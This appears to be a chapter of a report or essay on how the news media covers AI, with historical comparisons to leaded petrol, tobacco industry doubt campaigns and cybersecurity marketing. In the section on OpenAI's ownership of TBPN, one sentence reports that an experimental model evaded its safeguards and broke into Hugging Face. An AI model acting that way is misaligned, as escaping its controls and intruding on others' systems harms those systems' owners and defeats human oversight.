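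Some of the "negative" articles used the risk-of-inaction frame rather than warning about AI. The researchers' example of a negative headline is "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry", which is likely to send a builder to a vendor. Of the 27 articles about companies that used little or no AI, 78% were negative, including one headlined "Companies in Zealand are lagging behind on AI". The negative articles in this group made up about a fifth of all the negative articles in the study, although some were told from the perspective of an owner who had chosen not to adopt AI.

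Those 27 articles made up 5% of the total. According to European Union figures, 58% of Danish companies did not use AI that year. A Danish shop owner who followed this coverage could easily conclude that nearly everyone had adopted AI and that the few who hadn't were in trouble.

The trade articles may still be accurate. Many readers of an engineering weekly want to know how a machine works and whether it saves money, and a positive headline may describe a machine that does save money. The problem for non-experts is what the coverage leaves out, since regulation, responsibility and data security together make up only 6% of it.

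### When an AI company owns the show

Before OpenAI bought it, TBPN relied on advertising. Its sponsors included Google's Gemini, a rival to ChatGPT, and the financial technology companies Ramp and Plaid. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reports that the show expected $5 million in advertising revenue in 2025 and that the advertising business would wind down under OpenAI.

OpenAI did not disclose the price of the show, but Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* puts it at more than $100 million. That is at least 20 times the show's 2025 advertising revenue, which OpenAI was giving up, so the company plainly wasn't buying the show for its advertising income. Simo wrote that OpenAI wanted to help create a "constructive conversation" about AI and to gain the hosts' marketing skills.

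The independence promise has some substance. The agreement includes an "Editorial Independence Covenant" that limits OpenAI's influence over coverage, according to Tubefilter's *TBPN makes millions by covering Silicon Valley like ‘SportsCenter’* (2026). Co-host John Coogan said on air that the hosts could say whatever they wanted because the show was live. Sam Altman said he didn't expect them to go any easier on OpenAI.

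A covenant that stops an owner from vetoing a guest or an item can do little about the hosts' awareness of who funds the show, and these hosts also advise the company they cover. They had friendly ties before OpenAI's purchase too, since Altman had invested in Coogan's first company. QOSHE's *AI's 'Big Tobacco' Moment Is Coming* (2026), written a few days after the purchase, called the show's interviews with executives such as Altman "chummy". If the hosts already liked OpenAI, the purchase may not have changed what they say. It might instead keep a sympathetic show on the air and discourage rival executives from coming on to argue.

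In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had evaded its safeguards and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On TBPN, Coogan's co-host Jordi Hays said that "Anywhere there’s fear, there’s also an opportunity for commercial solutions to the problem". This is a reasonable remark for a business programme, but OpenAI, which owns the show, had caused the incident. One line from a show that fills fifteen hours a week proves little about the rest. A fair test would compare how TBPN covered AI accidents before and after April, and check whether it treated OpenAI's more gently than other companies'.

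Other podcasts have a financial stake in AI without belonging to an AI developer. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has committed billions of dollars to AI start-ups, produces *The a16z Show*. Four venture capitalists host *All-In*, which released an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" three days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with his warning about the leading labs. In the episode, David Sacks, one of the hosts, dismissed the warning as "all just vibes". Sacks had a point, since Coxon had offered no new evidence, but listeners would need to know what the hosts invest in to judge how hard they had looked for evidence themselves.

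A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends technology companies that own media. It accepts that the conflict of interest is a valid concern, but argues that people assume the worst when a technology company buys an outlet and hardly notice when a media company does. It adds that an owner committed to editorial quality can pay for it. I think this is right but incomplete, and ownership has one advantage over advertising because anyone can find out about it. A TBPN viewer who knows that OpenAI owns the show can allow for that, whereas readers of an outlet that depends on advertising can't allow for an article that an editor quietly dropped.

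Older publications have complicated ties as well. *The Atlantic* has a deal with OpenAI, and its chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, makes his own sponsored videos and podcasts, which he discussed with Kafka in *The Atlantic’s CEO on AI, Billionaire Owners, and Moonlighting as a Creator*. Tani (2026) reports in *CEO’s podcast sparks tensions atop The Atlantic* that one of the podcasts, *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, has caused friction at the magazine. The friction suggests that somebody there is trying to keep the magazine's journalism separate from its business.

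### Reporters who check, and news that frightens

Trade journalists have also done some of the best work on overclaiming. LawSites reported the dispute over the Stanford tests of legal research tools in detail, and LLRX traced how vendors had rewritten their promises. Lawyers face the consequences of a false citation, sometimes in court, which may be why publications for lawyers were quick to cover the problem.

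In January 2026, Digiday's *AI companies are staffing up for a reputation fight* reported that AI had "an image problem", and that Microsoft's AI division and Nvidia had just hired marketing chiefs to deal with it. It also noted that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering but was calling its Claude models "incredible" a few months later, after Nvidia had invested roughly $10 billion in the company. Digiday's readers are marketers, who would gain from more marketing jobs in AI, so the story didn't offend them. A trade publication may find it much easier to be sceptical about a company its readers don't buy from.

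There is also a serious argument that news in general leans towards alarm. Bad news attracts attention, and a chatbot that invents a court case makes a better story than one that drafts a letter correctly. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thesis on American coverage, found fear narratives about disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms, environmental costs and human extinction. Magalhães and Smit found comparisons with nuclear weapons in all three newspapers they studied.

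A manager who reads the business press can find plenty of bad news about AI there. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) drew on 12,385 articles about negative effects of AI, and the three American sites that supplied the most were Forbes (836), Fortune (593) and Business Insider (523). These sites publish a great deal, so the counts don't show that they are more negative about AI than other outlets.

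The technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose, who started a podcast with the US public broadcaster NPR in October 2026, are trying to avoid both habits. They intend to take warnings from AI companies' staff seriously, but they say they have always resisted being "doomer journalists", because coverage that leaves room only for panic can make people feel hopeless. In *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026), they also say that both the sceptics who think AI is overrated and the enthusiasts who want it everywhere are self-interested.

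Frightening general news doesn't correct cheerful trade news, because the two seldom cover the same topics. An article about deepfakes won't help a partner judge whether an AI assistant reads invoices correctly. When researchers on the same Danish programme visited small and medium-sized companies in autumn 2025, several companies asked for coverage that went beyond calling AI a threat or a revolution and showed how other firms were using it.

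## Leaded fuel and tobacco: how two industries reassured their customers

Outsiders usually can't tell whether a company that plays down a risk believes its own account, because they can't read its files. But an antitrust case against DuPont in the early 1950s made company papers about leaded petrol public, and whistleblowers and lawsuits later did the same for tobacco. Historians can therefore compare what these companies told customers with what their staff were writing at the time.

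### A cheap cure for engine knock

Car makers in the 1910s wanted more powerful engines, but ordinary petrol made such engines "knock". On December 9, 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a liquid lead compound, per gallon stopped the knocking. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, writes that lead was not technically the best additive Charles Kettering, GM's head of research, and his colleague Thomas Midgley had found. But it cost only about a penny a gallon, and Midgley estimated that it could earn about $36 million a year.

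Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison, and several scientists wrote to GM to warn it. In December 1922 the US Surgeon General asked whether anyone had considered the effect on public health. Midgley replied that the question had received "very serious consideration", although "no actual experimental data has been taken". GM and DuPont, which then owned part of GM, were still confident that lead would be impossible to detect in the average street. This reassurance was unwarranted, since the people offering it had just admitted that they had no data. Within weeks Midgley was turning down speaking engagements to recover in Florida from lead poisoning.

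Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, and the next year GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey (now part of ExxonMobil) set up a joint company to sell it under the name "Ethyl". Both the name and the advertising left out the lead. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) reproduces a 1927 advertisement from *Life* magazine that lists the fuel's advantages for taxis, racing cars and aeroplanes without mentioning lead.

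Between October 26 and 30, 1924, five men died at Standard Oil's plant at Bayway, New Jersey, where 49 people made tetraethyl lead. Another 35 suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. Workers already called the lead compound "loony gas" and held mock funerals for colleagues who took the better-paid jobs making it. The company's doctor told reporters that "nothing ought to be said about this matter in the public interest". Workers had died earlier at GM's site in Dayton and DuPont's in southern New Jersey. According to DuPont's own later history, the total was 16, plus a probable suicide.

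Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who had turned down GM's offer to study the additive because the terms gave him too little freedom, became its best-known critic. He first told newspapers that a car with engine trouble on Fifth Avenue could cause "gas poisoning and mania" in passers-by. He believed cars would carry undiluted tetraethyl lead in a second tank, a plan GM had once described to him but had since dropped. Henderson corrected himself within days and argued from then on that the harm would come slowly. His estimates of the lead dust that traffic would leave on Fifth Avenue ranged from 300 pounds to a ton a day. Midgley didn't dispute the lower figure, but said the dust would wash away.

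*Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) quotes an April 1925 speech in which Henderson predicted that lead poisoning would develop "so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. By 1950, nearly everyone was using it.

### What the companies told the public

The companies first claimed that the danger was confined to the factories. On October 30, 1924, Midgley poured a clear liquid over his hands in front of reporters, sniffed the bottle for a minute and blamed the deaths on workers who had ignored instructions. Kovarik suspects the liquid was glycerine. A month earlier, DuPont engineers visiting Bayway had found the safety precautions "grossly inadequate", and Standard had dismissed their warnings.

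The claim about motorists had more support. Petrol at the pump contained only about one part of the additive in a thousand, and Standard pointed out that more than 10,000 filling stations and garages had used it for over a year without reports of illness. But a lack of reports is weak evidence that a slow poison is safe. Henderson told a federal hearing that 999 ordinary doctors in 1,000 would fail to recognise a slight case of poisoning from inhaled lead. Drivers were like buyers who can't judge a service even after using it.

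The companies also said that nobody had shown any harm to the public, but they had gained influence over a government study of the question. In 1923 GM agreed to pay for research by the US Bureau of Mines on condition that the bureau issued no progress reports, because newspapers were "apt to give scare headlines". In June 1924 GM obtained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the new Ethyl company had the word "approval" added to the terms, which gave it a veto over the study. One bureau official explained that his staff deliberately left the word "lead" out of internal letters in case they leaked.

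The silence applied mainly to bad news. In July 1924, months before the bureau published anything, a GM research director wrote to the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust fumes. The bureau's report, released the day after the fifth Bayway death, described the danger of lead building up in the streets as "seemingly remote". Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading expert on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the researchers had kept the test animals in well-ventilated cages and had not let dust accumulate.

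Emery Hayhurst, a respected industrial hygienist, wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* that used the phrase "complete safety" about leaded fuel. Readers took it as the view of the profession. Hayhurst was a paid consultant to Ethyl. A labour group that trusted him was criticising government officials, and he was passing its criticisms on to them.

By 1925 the industry's most useful argument was that leaded fuel had no alternative. Midgley told chemists that April that tetraethyl lead was the only available material that could reduce knocking. But he knew of others. He had noted in a 1922 paper that alcohol and benzene were known to reduce knocking, and in internal memos he called alcohol "the fuel of the future". Sun Oil was selling an alcohol blend, and a Commerce Department report published a week before the federal hearing found that two dozen other countries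 routinely used alcohol in petrol. A few months after the hearing, Frank Howard of Standard Oil wrote to Kettering that benzene blends were "equal or superior" to Ethyl at preventing knock.

Kettering was more careful than Midgley. He accepted that alcohol and other compounds could work, but said they could not supply the great volume of ordinary petrol. That is an argument about cost and scale, and he might have won it. Midgley had turned the claim that nothing else was as cheap into the claim that there was nothing else, which made critics look like enemies of the motor car.

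### The hearing of May 1925

On May 20, 1925, more than 100 people from industry, labour, universities and government met in Washington at the Surgeon General's invitation. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation called the discovery of tetraethyl lead an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in experiments. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau replied that it was no gift of God for the men it had killed.

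Hamilton told Kettering in a corridor that there were thousands of things better than lead to put in petrol. He offered her twice her salary if she could name one. The organisers had expected the hearing to last four or five days and to include people who claimed to have found substitutes. At the last minute they decided that substitutes were outside its remit, and the hearing ended after one day.

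Most of the argument was about the burden of proof. Henderson wanted a rule against introducing such a substance until someone had proved it harmless. Henry Vaughan, president of the American Public Health Association, thought it wrong to ban a product without evidence that it had hurt the public, and said the statistics from large cities contained no such evidence. Rosner and Markowitz found that most public health experts sided with Vaughan. Some had private doubts. Frederick Flinn of Columbia University, who did research for Ethyl, wrote to a government official that he was convinced there was "some hazard", and asked him to keep that confidential.

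Ethyl suspended sales, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of university scientists. The committee had about seven months to compare 134 drivers and garage workers who had used leaded petrol, for up to about two years, with 57 who had not and with 61 men from factories full of lead dust. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban.

The committee knew how little it had tested. It warned that wider use might create conditions very different from those it had studied, and that even small amounts of lead stored in the body might eventually cause chronic disease. It urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue the work. Nobody continued it at public expense, and sales resumed.

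### How Ethyl came to set the standard of proof

Robert Kehoe, a physiologist at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director, took over the research. He also ran a laboratory named after Kettering. He wrote that since the committee had found no immediate danger, industry should pay for further studies. For about 40 years, he and his colleagues produced almost all research on the health effects of lead.

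Kehoe found lead in everybody he tested and concluded that lead in the body was natural. He argued that the body could get rid of it as long as the amount stayed below a threshold, and that the public was far below it. He set the threshold at the level where a doctor could see symptoms, which was 80 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in adults and 60 in children. This definition left out any damage that a doctor couldn't see at the bedside.

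The geochemist Clair Patterson undermined the first step in the 1960s. While trying to date the Earth, he discovered that lead contaminated his laboratory, clothes and hair, and that earlier scientists had mistaken this contamination for a natural level. He estimated that the air of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times more lead than it would naturally. Kehoe reviewed Patterson's 1965 paper for the journal and recommended publishing it so that others could see its errors "faced and demolished". Patterson lost research funding, and university board members who worked in the oil industry pressed for his dismissal.

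A rule that critics must first prove harm is especially hard to satisfy when everyone is exposed. Before the United States began to remove lead from petrol, virtually every American child had more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, the level at which officials later began to worry. Researchers looking for subtle effects on intelligence had hardly any unexposed children for comparison. *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (Bridbord and Hanson, 2009) describes how the industry could also require scientists to get approval before publishing, so that until the early 1970s the vast majority of relevant studies favoured the industry.

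Kehoe may well have believed what he taught. An honest scientist in his position could help the industry more than a dishonest one, because his conclusion followed from what he had chosen to measure.

### What New York's newspapers printed

Executives at Ethyl and GM blamed newspapers for the scandal of 1924, and historians repeated the charge for decades. Kovarik (1994), in *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, set out to document sensationalism in the coverage but didn't find it. He collected 124 articles that seven New York dailies printed between October 1924 and January 1926. Three people measured how much text came from each kind of source, and they agreed about 85% of the time where their work overlapped.

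| Share of text from | *The New York Times* | *The World* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Industry | 36% | 26% |
| University scientists | 17% | 42% |
| Government | 26% (state and local) | 19% |

In his dissertation, *The Ethyl Controversy*, Kovarik concluded that newspapers as a group gave industry sources far more credibility than any other kind. *The World*, a liberal paper, was the exception. It gave university scientists about 9,000 words, three times as many as *The New York Times* did. But space is an imperfect measure of credibility. The *Times* put a Standard Oil chemist's theory that the men "went insane because they worked too hard" in a front-page headline because the theory was extraordinary, yet the headline counts as space for industry.

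A *Times* editorial that November was more certain. It said there was "no measurable risk to the public" in the proper use of leaded petrol, and called this the scientific view "as opposed to the sentimental".

Kovarik is more critical of the reporters' idea of balance. They printed both Midgley's statement that no alternative worked and Hamilton's statement that one must exist. Midgley had published papers on alcohol and benzene in scientific journals that any large library held, but no reporter looked them up, so readers never learned that his statement was false.

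### What the petrol companies knew

The internal papers leave little doubt that the companies knew making tetraethyl lead was extremely dangerous and knew of other ways to stop knocking. A confidential DuPont report described the danger as "already well known" to all three companies before Bayway. The papers do not show that anyone at GM or Standard knew exhaust fumes would damage children's brains. In the 1920s nobody had the instruments to find out, and the companies had made sure they would control most of the research.

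Historians disagree about the alternatives to leaded petrol. Rosner and Markowitz wrote that it allowed the modern car to develop, which nearly accepts the industry's claim that it was necessary. Kovarik thinks that they and others took the companies at their word. However, his own evidence makes it hard to say that the companies simply suppressed a rival fuel. GM originally saw lead as a temporary way to run higher-compression engines, which could switch to alcohol when American oil ran out. Experts then expected that to happen soon, but Standard Oil, whose business was selling oil, had no plan to switch.

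### The end of leaded petrol

Leaded petrol began to disappear in the mid-1970s, when American car makers started fitting catalytic converters to clean up exhaust fumes. Lead destroys the converters, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to stock unleaded petrol for new cars.

Older cars would have gone on burning lead for years, so in December 1973 the EPA issued a separate rule to reduce lead in gasoline on health grounds. Bridbord and Hanson, two young officials who drafted the rule, recall that a lobbyist offered Hanson a much better-paid job and that an industry delegation told the head of the agency that lead was an essential mineral. Witnesses warned that the rule could endanger as many as 50 refineries. One small, old refinery closed, with the rule given as the reason. Ethyl sued and won before three judges in January 1975, but lost before the full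 appeals court in March 1976.

The share of American children aged one to five with more than 10 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood fell by 98% between the late 1970s and the turn of the century, partly because there was less lead in paint and food. Bridbord and Hanson attribute most of the fall to the reduction of lead in petrol. They are unlikely to be neutral about their own rule, but studies on six continents have found the same close relationship between lead in petrol and lead in blood. The EPA ordered a much faster phase-down from January 1986, and the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

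New Zealand did not remove lead from petrol until September 1996. Wilson and Horrocks (2008), in *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline*, attribute the delay partly to Associated Octel, the British company that supplied the lead additive. Horrocks had worked on the issue for Friends of the Earth, but much of the evidence is Octel's correspondence. In 1983 Octel's chief medical officer advised New Zealand's air pollution officer not to put monitors at busy road junctions, because the high readings "cause unnecessary alarm".

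By 1995 Octel was trying to raise alarm about unleaded petrol. Its newspaper advertisements, headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer", compared high-octane unleaded petrol with asbestos and cigarettes, but described lead as "a naturally occurring toxin, as are alcohol, sugar, and salt". The worry had a real basis, since the new fuel would put more benzene, which causes cancer, into exhaust fumes. But the advertisements didn't mention that leaded petrol contained other additives that scientists of the time thought likely to cause cancer. The energy minister had already begun to waver late in 1994, citing benzene.

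Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* (2022) credits the World Health Organization and the UN Environment Programme with completing the phase-out, and calls adding lead to petrol "a catastrophe for global health". Small piston-engined aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### The Frank Statement

In December 1953, cigarette makers faced a crisis. Research published in 1950 had linked smoking to lung cancer, and scientists now reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. The heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired John W. Hill, who ran a leading public relations firm. According to Braun, Klingelhöfer and colleagues (2024), in *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, Hill convinced them that supporting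 science would serve them better than shunning it.

On January 4, 1954, tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that medical research indicated many possible causes of lung cancer, that there was "no proof" that smoking was one of them, and that the authorities did not agree on the cause. They accepted an interest in people's health as "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to pay for research through a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

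Many of the statement's sentences were defensible on their own when it appeared. Lung cancer has several causes, and some scientists still doubted the link to smoking. Ronald Fisher, an eminent statistician who also consulted for British tobacco companies, later suggested that a gene might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. But a smoker reading the whole statement would have understood it as advice to wait for the research that the companies promised would settle the question.

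*Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of research revealed by the tobacco industry's files, neither meant to settle whether smoking was harmful. Lawyers controlled some studies so that the companies could hide the results. Other studies got wide publicity because they drew attention elsewhere, for instance to other causes of cancer and heart disease. Studies of the second kind could be sound, so peer reviewers had no reason to stop them, but their choice of question still reassured smokers.

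In 1983 and 1986 the International Advertising Association published a study of 16 countries, edited by the marketing professor J. J. Boddewyn, that found no sign that banning tobacco advertising reduced smoking. *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* (Davis, 2008) quotes a note in which Paul Bingham of that company described Boddewyn's booklet as one "which I ghost-wrote for him". Boddewyn presented the study's results to Congress three times. The study did not account for prices or incomes, and a later analysis of 22 countries that did found that comprehensive bans reduce smoking.

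By 1954, Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had already reviewed the published research for the company. He concluded in February 1953 that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. British tobacco scientists who toured American laboratories in 1958 reported that nearly everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. In 1969 an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote the best-known sentence in the industry's files, "Doubt is our product". Yet Braun and colleagues note that as late as 1999 the companies maintained that nobody had proved the health hazards of smoking.

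Even with these documents, people can still disagree about the early years. The historian Robert Proctor thinks the evidence was already conclusive in the 1950s, while others stress that many doctors remained unconvinced until the Surgeon General's report of 1964. A chemist's memo also doesn't prove what a chief executive believed, though it gets harder to argue that executives sincerely doubted the evidence with every year after 1964.

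Writers also disagree about who invented the method. Many credit the tobacco companies, but *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* argues that sugar producers used it first. The sugar industry set up its research foundation in 1943. In 1954, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett.

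### Cigarettes that seemed safer

Doubt about the science reassured smokers who wanted to believe there was no danger. To smokers who were still worried, the companies sold filter cigarettes, which went from under 1% of American cigarette sales in 1950 to about half in 1960. In the early 1950s, Lorillard advertised the filter in its Kent brand, which contained asbestos until 1956, as the greatest health protection in cigarette history.

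"Light" and "low tar" brands followed. Their makers could point to lower tar readings from a machine that smoked each cigarette in a fixed way. Many of these cigarettes had tiny holes in the filter that let in air and diluted the smoke. The machine left the holes open, but smokers cover them with their lips or fingers. They also take bigger puffs or smoke more to get the nicotine they want.

The American Cancer Society followed more than 900,000 adults from 1982 to 1988. Smokers of low-tar or very-low-tar brands died of lung cancer about as often as smokers of medium-tar filter cigarettes. Smokers of high-tar unfiltered cigarettes had a risk about 50% higher. Switching from those to a filter brand may have helped a little, but switching from a filter brand to "lights" did not, and people who quit did far better than those who made either switch.

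*The importance of the belief that “light” cigarettes are smoother* reports a national survey of smokers in South Korea, in which 25% agreed that light cigarettes were less harmful. About 26% thought that people who smoked them took in less tar, and 35% held at least one of these beliefs. Nearly 40% found light cigarettes smoother on the throat and chest, which may partly explain these mistaken beliefs, because smoother smoke feels safer. In the United States, *Deficiencies in public understanding about tobacco harm reduction* found that 22% of current smokers believed some types of cigarette were less harmful than others, compared with 10% of people who had never smoked. The US question was broader, so the two surveys aren't directly comparable.

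Most smokers in both surveys did not hold the belief, despite decades of marketing. But people's choices may reveal more than their answers to a general question. *What do we know about the effects of exposure to ‘Low alcohol’*, a review of research on product labels, covers three surveys that asked smokers which pack they would buy to reduce the risk to their health. The large majority chose a pack marked "light", "mild" or "ultra light".

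Removing the words helps, but perhaps not permanently. The same review describes two studies of national bans on such labels. Fewer smokers held the wrong beliefs after both bans, but in one study the beliefs later returned to their old level. *Misperceptions of "light" cigarettes abound* (Wilson, Weerasekera and colleagues, 2009) notes that the international tobacco treaty has an article on misleading labels for this reason.

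Not every safer-cigarette project was a trick. The US National Cancer Institute ran a programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette and invited the tobacco companies to join its planning group, assuming they wanted to sell one. In Britain, the government's first voluntary agreement with the industry, in 1972, put "health hints" on packs, including "leave a long stub". Gilmore and colleagues report that a 1989 planning document written for a major British company shows that the industry knew such agreements didn't work. The agreements kept compulsory rules away, and the hint implied that smokers could manage the risk themselves.

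### Passive smoking in the press

From the 1970s the tobacco industry faced evidence that smoke harmed other people too, and the European Environment Agency describes its response as a repeat of the 1950s. Press coverage gives some idea of how well this worked. *Print media coverage of research on passive smoking* (Kennedy and Bero, 1999) analysed 272 newspaper and magazine articles published between 1981 and 1994 and found that 168 of them (62%) concluded that the research was controversial.

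That was a fair description in the early 1980s, but by 1986 the Surgeon General had concluded that passive smoking causes lung cancer in healthy non-smokers. Most of the coverage probably came after that. The number of articles rose from four in 1981 to 57 in 1992, and 1992 and 1994 together account for a third of the total. The 62% doesn't show that tobacco companies caused the impression. Reporters like to present two sides of a story, and research by Warner and colleagues suggests that magazines also had cigarette advertising to consider.

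In June 1986 *The Times* of London reported an inconclusive study under the headline "passive smoking: no significant danger", telling readers it involved more than 12,000 people. Peto and Doll (1986) pointed out in *Passive smoking* that the relevant figures came from only 47 married lung cancer patients who had never smoked. The study's best estimate was that marrying a smoker raised the risk by about 10%, but with so few patients, the data were compatible with anything from half the normal risk to 2.4 times it. The study was too small to show a danger or to rule out a large one. Within three days the industry-funded Tobacco Advisory Council was using the article.

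### What the 2006 judgment found

In 1998 the largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits by most of the states. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community?* reports that the settlement dissolved three industry bodies, including the successor to the 1954 research committee. The federal government brought its own civil case in 1999, under a law designed to fight organised crime. It had to show that its claims were more likely true than not, a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

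In August 2006, Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the tobacco companies had conspired for about 50 years to deceive the public. She found that they had falsely denied that smoking causes disease, that nicotine is addictive, and that they marketed to young people. They had also hidden their control of nicotine levels and disputed the dangers of passive smoking while knowing of them. They had promoted light cigarettes as less harmful, and as a reason not to quit, although they knew that smokers made up for the lower nicotine yield. She wrote that they had sold their product "with zeal, with deception, with a single-minded focus on their financial success".

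The judgment is the strongest evidence of intent in either industry, because the companies' lawyers had every chance to contest the documents. Its practical effect was smaller, partly because an appeals court had already ruled that the government couldn't recover past profits. Kessler banned words such as "light" and "low tar", barred the companies from recreating their old research bodies, and ordered them to publish corrections. The companies appealed over the ban and then over the wording of the corrections, which began to appear in newspapers and on television in November 2017, almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

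## Cybersecurity products: fear in the pitch, reassurance in the product

Ethyl and the cigarette companies sold mostly to the public. Security software is a closer precedent for AI, because its buyers are often businesses, and the managers who choose it can rarely test it. They also get little feedback on whether it works. Many firms would go years without a serious break-in even if their software did nothing, and the theft of a client list can go unnoticed because the original stays in place. When an employee opens a fake invoice, colleagues may blame the employee rather than the filter that let it through.

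A security company can't rely on reassurance alone, since few people pay for protection from a danger they haven't thought about. Its pitch therefore uses a figure or story to raise fear, then presents the product as the way to relieve it. Buyers have to check the claims about both the danger and the product, because a real danger doesn't prove that the product works.

### A market where neither side knows

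The usual explanation for bad security products is Akerlof's market for lemons, in which sellers know the quality and buyers don't. The blog Schneier on Security applied it to Secustick, a supposedly secure storage device that didn't encrypt its data and had a password that was easy to bypass.

Grigg (2008) argues in *The Market for Silver Bullets* that sellers of security, like buyers, usually don't know how good the products are. Software engineers call a product a "silver bullet" when people present it as effective without rational grounds.

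| | Seller knows the quality | Seller doesn't know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Buyer knows** | Ordinary goods | "Limes", such as insurance, where customers know their own risks better than the insurer does |
| **Buyer doesn't know** | Lemons, such as used cars | Silver bullets, such as security |

Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. The owner and the manufacturer can both check that it beeps, but neither can easily check that it prevents burglaries. A burglar hired to test it might be incompetent or dishonest, and a real burglar will look for whatever the hired one missed.

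He also gives a formula for what a security product is worth. If a break-in would cost C and has probability p in a given year, a product that cuts the cost by a share S and the probability by a share s is worth Cp(S + s − sS) a year. Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in would cost the accountancy practice $50,000 and has a 10% chance of happening each year. A product that cuts the cost by a quarter and the probability by 40% is then worth $2,750 a year.

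The partners can't learn S and s from experience. They would avoid a break-in in 90% of years without the product and 94% of years with it. To have a good chance of detecting that difference, a study would need to follow about 700 firms with the product and 700 without it for a year. A vendor that hasn't done a similar study doesn't know what its product is worth, even if its recommendation is sincere.

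A rule that makes sellers reveal what they know can help buyers in a market for lemons, but sellers in a market for silver bullets have little to reveal until someone collects the data.

Grigg thinks buyers in this position choose whatever protects them from blame. After a break-in, bad publicity can cost a company more than the theft, and its competitors have a reason to point out what it did differently. A company with the same products as everyone else is harder to single out. Companies therefore settle on a standard set, which they call best practices. After that, they have little reason to drop a useless product or add a good one first.

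Grigg acknowledges that his evidence is mostly anecdotal. A study by the research firm Forrester, paid for by Microsoft and the security company RSA, offers a little more evidence. According to Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), nearly every company in the study rated its security measures as equally effective, regardless of its spending or number of incidents. So these buyers apparently couldn't tell what worked, but the result doesn't show whether sellers could. Secustick's maker could surely have found out that its device stored data unencrypted, so "lemon" suits that product better.

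### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Many of the frightening figures are estimates of the cost of cybercrime. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) lists public claims from about two years that range from $560 million to $1 trillion. The largest came from AT&T's chief security officer, in testimony to the US Senate. These claims don't all measure the same thing, but even the FTC's estimates for identity theft alone were $47 billion in 2004, $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008.

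Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft's research arm, blame the way surveys scale up their answers. If researchers ask 1,000 people about their losses and apply the result to a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One respondent who reports losing $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

In the invented example below, 20 of the 1,000 people are victims, and each of them really lost $500.

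| What the 20 victims report | Total in the survey | National estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $500 each | $10,000 | $2.0 billion |
| One forgets and reports nothing | $9,500 | $1.9 billion |
| One reports $50,000 | $59,500 | $11.9 billion |

A forgetful victim can lower the total only by what that person lost, but nothing limits an exaggeration. The errors therefore don't cancel out.

Something similar happened in the FTC's 2006 survey of nearly 5,000 people. The researchers discarded two answers, one because it wasn't about identity theft and the other because it was inconsistent with the record. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it.

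Gartner's surveys of phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money) found few victims and very uneven losses. About 128 of the 4,000 people in its 2006 survey said they were victims, so the top 1% of victims was one person. In its 2007 survey the average loss was $857, but the median (the middle victim's loss) was only $200. Assuming that losses follow a Pareto distribution, a formula economists use to describe wealth, Florêncio and Herley calculate that when losses are this uneven, the top 1% of victims account for 59% of the total. More than half of such an estimate could therefore depend on one person's unchecked answer.

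Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely to respond, the survey will overstate their share of the population about fivefold. Gartner's estimate of the share of people who fall victim to phishing was about ten times higher than estimates made without surveys, although some of those were Florêncio and Herley's own.

Surveys can also underestimate losses, because a sample of 1,000 may miss the few people who lost the most. But a vendor has little reason to open its pitch with a low estimate. Florêncio and Herley conclude that nobody should trust these surveys. Their argument applies to the estimated totals, and doesn't show that cybercrime is rare or harmless. They suggest ignoring any estimate that gives an average loss without the median.

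### LifeLock's guarantee

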